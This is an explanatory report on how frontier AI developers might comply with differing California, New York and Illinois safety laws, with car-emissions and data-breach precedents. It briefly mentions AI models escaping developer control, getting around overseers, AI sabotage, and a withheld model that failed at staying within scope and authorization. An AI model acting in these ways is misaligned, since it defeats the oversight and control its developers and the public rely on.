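# Whether frontier AI developers can obey differing state safety laws with one national model

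## What the state laws cover and what splitting a model would mean

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose AI models, chiefly to reduce the risk that those models cause or contribute to disasters. Three American states have passed one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on January 1, 2027, although the heaviest Illinois duties start a year later. Congress has passed no equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September. A House draft from June would displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption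 of state laws* (2026).

The companies these laws regulate sell nationally, so customers in Chicago and Houston normally use the same model. If state rules differ, a developer can apply one set of rules everywhere or split the model, offering different versions in different states. Lawyers who advise the industry mostly expect developers to apply one set of rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have already created a de facto national standard (a state rule that companies follow everywhere although only some states require it), because developers will operate both in those states and across the country. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) more cautiously calls the standard "emerging". Both alerts predict what companies will choose to do, and whether they are right depends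 a good deal on the cost of splitting, which varies enormously between parts of an AI service.

### Who the laws cover

The three statutes share their core definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so even a huge weather-forecasting model would probably fall outside the laws. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative tracker's copy of the California law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* word these definitions nearly identically.

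Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now cross that threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. California's law addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If California's legislature acted on such advice and the other two did not, the three states would no longer regulate the same models.

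The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory inside a very large company qualifies. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish a basic report when they release a model and tell the state about serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only use, host or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers. A hospital that runs a chatbot on a rented model, for example, has no duties under these laws.

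The laws also address a narrow set of harms. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

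Crowell & Moring read the laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever its offices are. That includes effectively every major developer in the world.

### The layers of an AI service

A product like Claude or ChatGPT is a stack of parts, and the company can change the upper parts without changing the lower ones.

The model weights are at the bottom. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a separate set of weights for one state would mean repeating the most expensive thing these companies do. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the main definition of a frontier model in New York's original bill required more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The amended law has no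 dollar figure, but the old one is still a reasonable order of magnitude. Training one model for each of the three states and one for everybody else would take four training runs, which would cost something above $400 million in computing for each generation of models, before salaries and testing.

It is hard to think of a safety rule that would force a company to train a separate model for one state. Such a rule would have to concern the model's training data. Even if a state barred companies from offering models there that were trained on photographs of its residents, a developer would more likely leave those photographs out of its national model's training data than train two models.

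After the main training run comes post-training, in which developers adjust the model's weights further through fine-tuning (training on examples of the responses they want) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good responses). This stage shapes much of a model's behavior, including what it refuses to do. A developer could post-train a separate version for one state from the same base model without paying for a second main training run, but it would then have two sets of weights. Each would need its own safety testing, because an adjustment meant to change one behavior can shift others. Each would also need its own servers, which the company could no longer pool to meet peaks in demand.

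Splitting a model could also add reporting duties. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is itself a frontier model, because the computing used to train the original counts toward the copy's total. All three laws require developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. A developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial. A company that post-trained a separate model to satisfy Illinois could therefore have to write an additional report for California.

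Safeguards are separate from the weights and act while the model is running. They include system instructions, the standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts or responses for dangerous content. Anthropic already varies safeguards by type of customer, though not by state. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Stephane Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a configuration overlay that it applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

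According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, prompts to Fable 5 pass through classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Fable 5 can then refuse a flagged request or hand it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, with a message telling the user about the switch. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

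A state-specific version could work in the same way, with the user's location choosing the configuration. It might need a new classifier, but it would not require retraining the model itself and would use very little extra computing. Most of the expense would be in testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (people attacking the system to find its weaknesses) and external adversarial testing before the launch of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organizations. A second configuration would need only enough testing to show that the changed part had not created a new weakness. But each time somebody found a way around the safeguards, the company would have to fix and recheck every configuration.

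Product features are the software around the model, such as the app, the memory of past conversations, and the tools that let the model act. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes one important type, the "harness", which is a platform such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code that lets a model control and automate functions of a computer. Software companies routinely switch features off for some users, and doing so doesn't change the model. The cost is mainly engineering and customer support, and it grows with the number of switches because testers have to check the combinations.

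Access rules determine who may use the service. A developer could block a state, or admit only customers there who meet some condition. Either is hard to do well, because an internet address gives only a rough location and a user can disguise it. A developer that sells through a programming interface may see only the server of its business customer, whose own users may be in all fifty states. Blocking would also lose a developer many potential customers, because California, New York and Illinois together hold roughly a fifth of the US population.

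Withdrawing from a state would not necessarily end a developer's duties there. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company with no development work there could in principle avoid the law by withdrawing. DLA Piper notes that the California and Illinois laws do not require any such in-state activity. A company that trains its models in California could hardly escape that state's law by turning away Californian customers.

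Federal action has already shown that restricting access to models can be a blunt tool. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that on June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive barring people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. According to Quartz, the models were shut down only days after their launch.

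The top layer is the documents and filings, which are the published safety framework, the transparency report, and the incident reports and registration forms sent to state offices. A state-specific version of these requires time from lawyers and safety staff and any fee the state charges, but no change to the model. Some of the work overlaps by design, since all three laws accept a system card (the long technical document that developers already publish with a new model) as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

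Rules about developers' documents are popular. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS finds that heavier bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. One of the heavier bills, California's vetoed SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. But a rule about documents can also constrain the systems those documents describe. A large frontier developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, so if the framework promises a certain filter, removing the filter is a violation. The framework covers the company's frontier models themselves, so the promise is not limited to the copies that Californians use.

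### Three ways two laws can differ

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer learns facts that give it good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. The term covers a few events defined in the laws, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Imminent danger to anyone would trigger a 24-hour rule in California, New York and Illinois, but suppose there is none. California then allows 15 days from discovery to report the incident, until March 16, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. These deadlines differ only in degree, so a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline is on time in all three states.

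An incident report goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. Illinois requires one copy for its emergency management agency and another for its attorney general. This is a difference of form, in which laws with much the same aim prescribe different formats, dates or recipients, and the developer does the paperwork more than once. The contents barely vary (the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened), so a developer could send the same page or so to all four offices, but filing in California does not satisfy New York's requirement. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, which they must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

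Some state rules on format differ only in how strict they are. Illinois requires the summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, while California and New York specify no such format, so one machine-readable report on the company's website satisfies all three.

Two state laws conflict when one requires what the other forbids. In a hypothetical example, State A requires every chatbot to decline all questions about a list of toxins, and State B bars chatbots from declining any question that a standard textbook answers. If a student asks how botulinum toxin paralyzes a muscle, the chatbot must decline in State A and answer in State B, so no single product is lawful in both. The developer has to split the model, leave one of the states, or get a court to strike down one of the rules. To split the model, the developer could use the same weights in both states and configure the safeguards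 differently in each.

The three real statutes contain clauses that prevent some conflicts. Each lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to comply with another state or federal law, so the developer could black out a fact that one state required it to publish and another required it to keep secret. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government.

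When state laws differ only in degree, a developer can use one product everywhere, but that isn't necessarily the cheapest choice. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Suppose a hypothetical state law required a filter so sensitive that it interrupted 20% of sessions instead of under 5%. Applying that filter nationally would annoy customers in the 49 states that don't require it, and a developer might well decide that testing and maintaining a second configuration would cost less. Training a second set of weights, however, costs so much that a company would accept a great deal of unnecessary strictness to avoid it.

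Whether a state law forces developers to split their models, or sets the rule for the whole country, depends on which layer the law affects and whether it differs from other states' laws in degree or form, or conflicts with them. A difference of form in the filings means more work for the compliance department. A conflict over safeguards forces a split, though a large developer can probably afford it. Only a conflict over the weights themselves would make a company choose between training a second model and withdrawing from a state.

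## Car emissions and data-breach notices as earlier tests

Carmakers had to decide whether to make different versions of a product for different states decades before AI developers did, and the best-known theory about that choice takes its name from their experience. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way strict rules in a large, rich market lead other places to pass stricter laws. Producers elsewhere redesign their products to keep their Californian customers. Once they have paid for the redesign, they have less reason to fight a strict law at home, and may even welcome one that makes local rivals spend the same money.

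Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a second route in a 2012 article and a 2020 book about European Union rules, both titled *The Brussels Effect*. Companies follow a strict rule everywhere although no other government has copied it. Lawyers mean this when they call the frontier AI laws a de facto national standard. Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions. The market must be too big for companies to abandon. Its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and must choose strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, who are mostly less mobile than investment capital. Finally, the company's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning two versions cost more to make than one strict version for everybody. The first four conditions explain why a company obeys a strict state's rule in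 that state, but only non-divisibility explains why it obeys the rule elsewhere.

A company may follow one standard everywhere for legal, technical or economic reasons. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, and a company can't easily separate its users' data by location if it doesn't know where they are. The most common reason is economic. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in California, and meeting California's emission standard costs $120 per car. Selling the California car nationwide would add $120 to the cost of each of the other 900,000 cars, or $108 million that no law requires it to spend. The company will do it if designing, certifying, stocking and shipping two versions would cost more than that.

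The answer depends on the cost per car and the number of strict states. The $120 is the California regulator's 1996 estimate of what its 1990 standards had cost per car, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). In 1994 the carmakers had forecast $788. At that cost, the unnecessary spending would be $709 million, and two versions would probably be cheaper. A single design becomes more attractive if more states adopt the strict standard. California and 11 other states now account for 29% of new-vehicle sales, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*. If our carmaker's sales followed that pattern, the unnecessary spending at $120 per car would fall from $108 million to about $85 million.

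### Two kinds of car

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government started developing a national program. In 1965 James Quigley, a federal health official, warned senators about carmakers facing different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania: "You would go out of your mind". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, except for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had. California needs a federal waiver for its standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few grounds for denial, such as that California doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

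In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's emissions standards, provided that they copied them exactly and gave two years' notice. According to the National Research Council, Congress reasoned that carmakers had to build a California car anyway, so selling it in more states would add little burden. A 1990 amendment barred any state from causing the creation of a "third vehicle" different from both the California car and the federal one, which in effect capped the number of versions at two. No federal law sets a similar cap for frontier AI rules.

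Carmakers did build separate versions for California. In 1980, Corvettes sold there came only with an automatic gearbox and a 305-cubic-inch engine that Chevrolet also put in its ordinary models. WebCars!'s *Rough Times for California Corvette C3 Fans*, an enthusiast's history, explains that automatic cars passed the state's emissions test more easily. Separate versions were practical partly because California could enforce its rules at the point of sale. The state barred dealers from selling a new car without proof of California certification, and the penalty was $5,000 per vehicle.

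The pressure toward one design came from other states. In 1990 California approved its low-emission-vehicle program, which limited the average emissions of each maker's fleet and tightened the limit every year. The hydrocarbon limit for passenger cars fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. New York, Massachusetts and Maine adopted the program between 1991 and 1993, and ten more northeastern jurisdictions had pledged to do so. In the fall of 1993 the makers offered to voluntarily sell cleaner cars in the 49 other states if the northeastern states gave up California's program.

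The negotiations took more than four years. The resulting program brought cleaner cars to the Northeast from 1999 and to the rest of the country from 2001, and the EPA set it up so that makers could design and test cars to one set of standards nationwide. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join. The National Research Council concluded that makers will spend heavily to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That seems right, but the deal doesn't clearly show what two designs cost, because the makers also got relief from the most expensive part of California's program, which required 2% of the cars that large makers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions, rising to 10% in 2003.

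The deal did not end the division either. New federal standards, known as Tier 2, applied from 2004, but California tightened its own in the same year. Honda told the National Research Council that it tried to certify at least some vehicles to both standards, to avoid having to match cars to states. The law firm Foley & Lardner therefore oversimplified when it wrote that Tier 2 left makers producing separate cars for California and for the other states. General Motors kept full-time staff checking that its sales within each state that followed California met the required average. Congress's assumption in 1977 was thus only partly correct, because even an identical standard created new work when each state applied it separately.

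Makers of handheld garden equipment told the council that two standards would raise their distribution costs even if they sold the same product everywhere, because they would need separate stock numbers to prove which units California had certified.

The federal government brought its car emissions standards fully into line with California's. EPA (2014) announced Tier 3 standards, starting in 2017, that it had coordinated with California so that makers could sell the same vehicles in all 50 states. General Motors praised the agency for "creating one set of emissions standards for our vehicles nationwide", according to Mobility Engineering's *EPA Finalizes Tier 3 Program for Lower Vehicle Emissions and Low-Sulfur Gasoline*. In 2019, the Stanford University publication *& the West* wrote that automakers didn't design vehicles for different standards and that California's rules had become the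 de facto national standard. It credited the size of the market that followed California, about a third of car sales. But by then the federal standard had largely caught up, so makers that sold one design were mostly doing what federal law required. This fits Vogel's account better than Bradford's, because California's program showed that the technology was cheap, other states threatened to copy it, and the federal government then raised its own standard.

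California's zero-emission requirement did not become a national standard. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion on zero-emission cars, California repeatedly weakened the rule, and by 2006 the National Research Council judged that the electric cars the state had envisioned appeared to have failed. A sales quota is also easy to confine to one state, because a company can send its electric cars there and its gasoline cars elsewhere. There was a little spillover into Maine, which had not adopted the requirement by 2004 but whose neighbors had, and carmakers sold some of the advanced low-emission cars there too.

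### The federal move against California's waivers

California returned to quotas with a rule requiring electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars sold in the state in 2026 and 100% in 2035. In 2025, Congress voted to cancel the federal approval for that rule and for two sets of truck rules. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority of Congress block recent agency rules (Jones Day, *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues*, 2025). President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

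The states argue that a waiver is a decision about one applicant, not a rule, so the act doesn't apply. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both taken that view. The states may still lose. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reports that at a hearing in February 2026 the judge said certain claims faced "a significant challenge". In July an appeals court ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers could join the case.

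In June 2026 the Trump administration relabeled four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and garden equipment, as rules, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026). On September 2 a judge in Washington blocked the EPA from sending them to Congress for repeal. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*, writes that if the administration succeeds, California would be barred indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

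California's influence over cars has always depended on a federal exception, which Congress can narrow regardless of the economics of car production. State AI laws need no waiver today, but a federal law could override them.

### Letters to 35,000 people, then to 145,000

The other earlier case is California's data-breach law, SB 1386, which took effect on July 1, 2003. It requires companies to tell California residents when certain personal information about them has leaked. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company, sold background information about people to insurers, landlords and government agencies. When it discovered that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had gained access to its records, no other state had such a law.

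ChoicePoint detected possible fraud in some Los Angeles accounts in October 2004 and told the county sheriff. The company said the lead investigator asked it to wait until January before informing consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005). It then began writing to about 35,000 people in California. On February 16, 2005, it announced that it was writing to 110,000 more in the rest of the country.

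Reports agree on that order of events but not on why the company changed course. ChoicePoint said it expanded the notices after investigators told it that the fraud ring appeared to be national, according to the Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). In *ChoicePoint*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the company had at first said it would not notify anyone outside California because the law didn't require it. Internet News' *ChoicePoint Data Theft Fallout Spreads to 145,000* describes state attorneys general pressing the company to notify people in other states. Both explanations could be true, but the way ChoicePoint counted the people affected suggests that it was thinking about the California law throughout. According to the ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*, ChoicePoint admitted in a securities filing that it reached its total of 145,000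 by counting only records accessed after July 1, 2003, the day the California law took effect. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, announcing a settlement between ChoicePoint and 44 attorneys general in 2007, put the number of people affected at more than 163,000.

Breach notices are easy to divide by state because every letter has a state in its address, and ChoicePoint at first warned only Californians. Either choice was cheap, since postage for the other 110,000 letters came to about $41,000 at most at the 2005 first-class rate of 37 cents. The division became hard to sustain because people in other states learned of it. A car buyer in Ohio probably didn't mind lacking California's emissions equipment, but an Ohioan whose records had gone to criminals had good reason to mind that only Californians had received a warning. Reputation and political pressure can therefore make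 something non-divisible even when separate versions cost almost nothing to produce.

The public documents that frontier AI laws require are even harder to vary by state, because a developer posts its safety framework on a website that people in every state can read. Customers are much less likely to notice that a classifier is stricter in one state than in another.

### Fifty notice laws

Companies' voluntary notices did not satisfy legislators for long. TeachPrivacy's *ChoicePoint Data Breach* recounts that many states passed breach-notice laws after the ChoicePoint affair. Alabama and South Dakota were the last two, in 2018. Congress never enacted a general breach-notice law to replace the state laws, so companies had more differences to manage than when only California had such a law.

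Breach-notice laws apply according to where the affected person lives, so a company with a national breach first sorts the victims by state. Some differences between the laws are only of degree. Colorado and Florida allow 30 days to notify residents and Texas allows 60, so a company can meet all three deadlines by sending every notice within 30 days. Other differences concern form, such as which state officials must receive a copy and how many victims trigger that duty. Companies typically write one main letter and add a page of contact details and rights for residents of particular states.

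A company can't send the same data-breach letter to residents of California and Massachusetts. California requires the letter to explain what happened, under the heading "What Happened," while Massachusetts forbids the letter to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. Companies have written a separate letter for Massachusetts for years because changing a few paragraphs costs them very little. AI developers might handle conflicting state requirements for documents in a similar way, but this example doesn't show how they would handle a conflict over the model itself.

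### When companies divide anyway

Bradford's theory predicts that companies will treat places differently whenever that is cheaper than following the strictest rule everywhere, and large technology companies have done so. In 2018, shortly before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms of service to its American company's, which kept them outside the new law. In March 2024, Apple began letting iPhone users in the European Union install apps from rival stores, as a new European law required, but did not offer the same to Americans. Both companies offered much the same product everywhere and changed only what the law covered. AI services also vary by place in some respects.

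Even when a single national standard emerges, it may be weaker than the strictest state's. In the 1990s, carmakers agreed to meet most of California's tailpipe limits nationwide, but not its electric-car quota. If AI developers settled on a common practice, they might similarly follow the cheap parts of a strict state's law everywhere, and either follow the expensive parts only in that state or lobby against them.

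Outsiders can rarely check whether a product is non-divisible, because that depends on what two versions would cost, and the companies hold the figures. The National Research Council asked manufacturers how separate emission standards affected their production and inventory costs, but they declined to provide the data. Its committee could describe the kinds of expense involved but couldn't say how large they were. Companies that want one lenient national rule have a reason to exaggerate the cost of making separate versions, as the carmakers' $788 forecast for equipment that turned out to cost about $120 suggests. An AI developer that says it can't offer different safeguards in different states should also be asked for its figures.

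## California's SB 53 in its first year

California has been the only state with a frontier AI law in force during 2026, so SB 53 is the only evidence so far of how developers respond to one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The analysis describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states.

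### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside testers. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, draws on national and international standards, and makes sure that its staff follow the framework. The remaining topics are when the developer will update the framework and the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a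 model gets around the people and software overseeing it.

The developer has to review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must state seven basic facts in its transparency report for a new or modified model, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way for the public to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework.

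SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A developer couldn't avoid this duty by offering Californians a different product, because the duty doesn't depend on what it sells.

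Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A large developer that described a safety test it had never run would probably break both rules. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence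 that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped safety test probably doesn't qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

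Penalties scale with severity up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law without risking this fine.

SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This prevents differing local rules on the subject within California.

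### A law that holds companies to their own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to decide for itself what a model must refuse to do, what test result is too dangerous, and when it must hold a model back. The developer must then publish these decisions and act on them.

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developer A promised in its framework that outside testers would check the safeguards on any such model before release. Developer B wrote that it would consult outside experts where appropriate. Both statements address the topic the law requires. If both developers release their models without outside testing, A has violated California law and B probably has not.

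This design makes SB 53 very unlikely to conflict with another state's law over the model itself. A developer can satisfy California by accurately describing what it already does everywhere. If another state required a safeguard that contradicted that description, the developer could change its framework and publish its reasons. The law's national effect therefore depends largely on what companies choose to promise.

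Supporters see the freedom as an advantage. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, praised it for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, and argued that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensified. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public might not learn of the change until some weeks after it took effect.

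Critics object that companies write the standards they are judged by. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues that these standards are largely inadequate and that companies tend to back away from their commitments when keeping them would delay a model. A company's lawyers also have good reason to make a promise vaguer once it is enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best-documented responses to SB 53, have each kept their more ambitious voluntary policy separate from the document they wrote for regulators.

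### What the developers published

Publishing a safety framework was already common among frontier AI developers when SB 53 made it compulsory. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that these documents became a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The California legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks a best practice, but that their reporting was not all consistent or sufficient, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If SB 53 is a de facto national standard, the companies had largely set that standard themselves, whereas car manufacturers had to add equipment to meet California's rules.

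Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic announced that the document would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, and might go beyond the law or differ from it. In a later post about that policy, Anthropic named California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requirements that it meets through public documents including the compliance framework. (The EU code is a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's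 AI Act.)

By July 2026, Anthropic's framework also covered harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). The EU code lists this risk but California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it, so Anthropic probably added it more because of the EU code than because of California's law. The addition is in the same document that Anthropic uses for California.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and its public summary of how it meets the EU code. It uses one term, "systemic risk", for the harms that either set of rules covers. It describes three tiers of increasing danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory. If a model's remaining risks are unacceptable, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without further safeguards, and the promise has no geographical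 limit.

A few of OpenAI's commitments depend on the jurisdiction. It promises to update a model's report if new facts undermine its reasons for accepting the risks, but only where the model is subject to the EU's AI Act. It also promises to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU code, but makes no matching promise about California's law. These differences affect what OpenAI has to write and when, but don't require a European or Californian version of the model.

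xAI, the developer of the Grok models, updated its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) states near the beginning that the document complies with California's act. Its name changed too. A comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, lists the August 2025 version as a "Risk Management Framework", whereas the new title uses the statute's own term.

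The opening of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, states the company's goals and does not mention any particular law. The framework focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. PPC Land reports that Meta declined to sign the EU's general-purpose AI code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties. Meta therefore had less reason than OpenAI to write one document for both the US and Europe.

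Google DeepMind already had roughly the kind of document that SB 53 requires when Newsom signed the law. The Future of Life Institute dates version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework to September 22, 2025, a week before the signing.

None of these companies appears to have written a framework that covers only the models it offers in California. Such a framework would probably not comply with SB 53, which requires a developer's framework to cover its frontier models wherever its customers are.

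### Who does the work

OpenAI's framework gives the clearest picture of how a company organizes compliance. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The head of safety systems, head of preparedness, chief information security officer, chief compliance officer and general counsel can propose changes to the framework, as can the Safety Advisory Group and other executives. The legal department runs the process, determines which changes are necessary, and decides which factors to consider in the yearly review, such as new laws or more capable models. Material changes go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish company's board.

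When a new state law passes, OpenAI's lawyers deal with it first, checking whether the existing text covers it. Safety staff supply the evaluations that the text describes, most of which they would have to run anyway for the company's own purposes. A state could still create substantial work for them by demanding a test that no other jurisdiction requires.

Anthropic publishes less about who maintains its compliance document. Under its voluntary policy, it issues risk reports on its systems every three to six months. Outside reviewers examine the reports, and Anthropic shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

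No developer is known to have changed a model for Californians, or kept one from them, because of SB 53. The most prominent decision to withhold a model during the year applied everywhere. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the risk of violating SB 53 influenced that decision. OpenAI's own framework would have barred the release if the remaining risks were unacceptable, and SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, but a $1 million fine is small compared with the stakes of a model launch.

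### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) under OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework.

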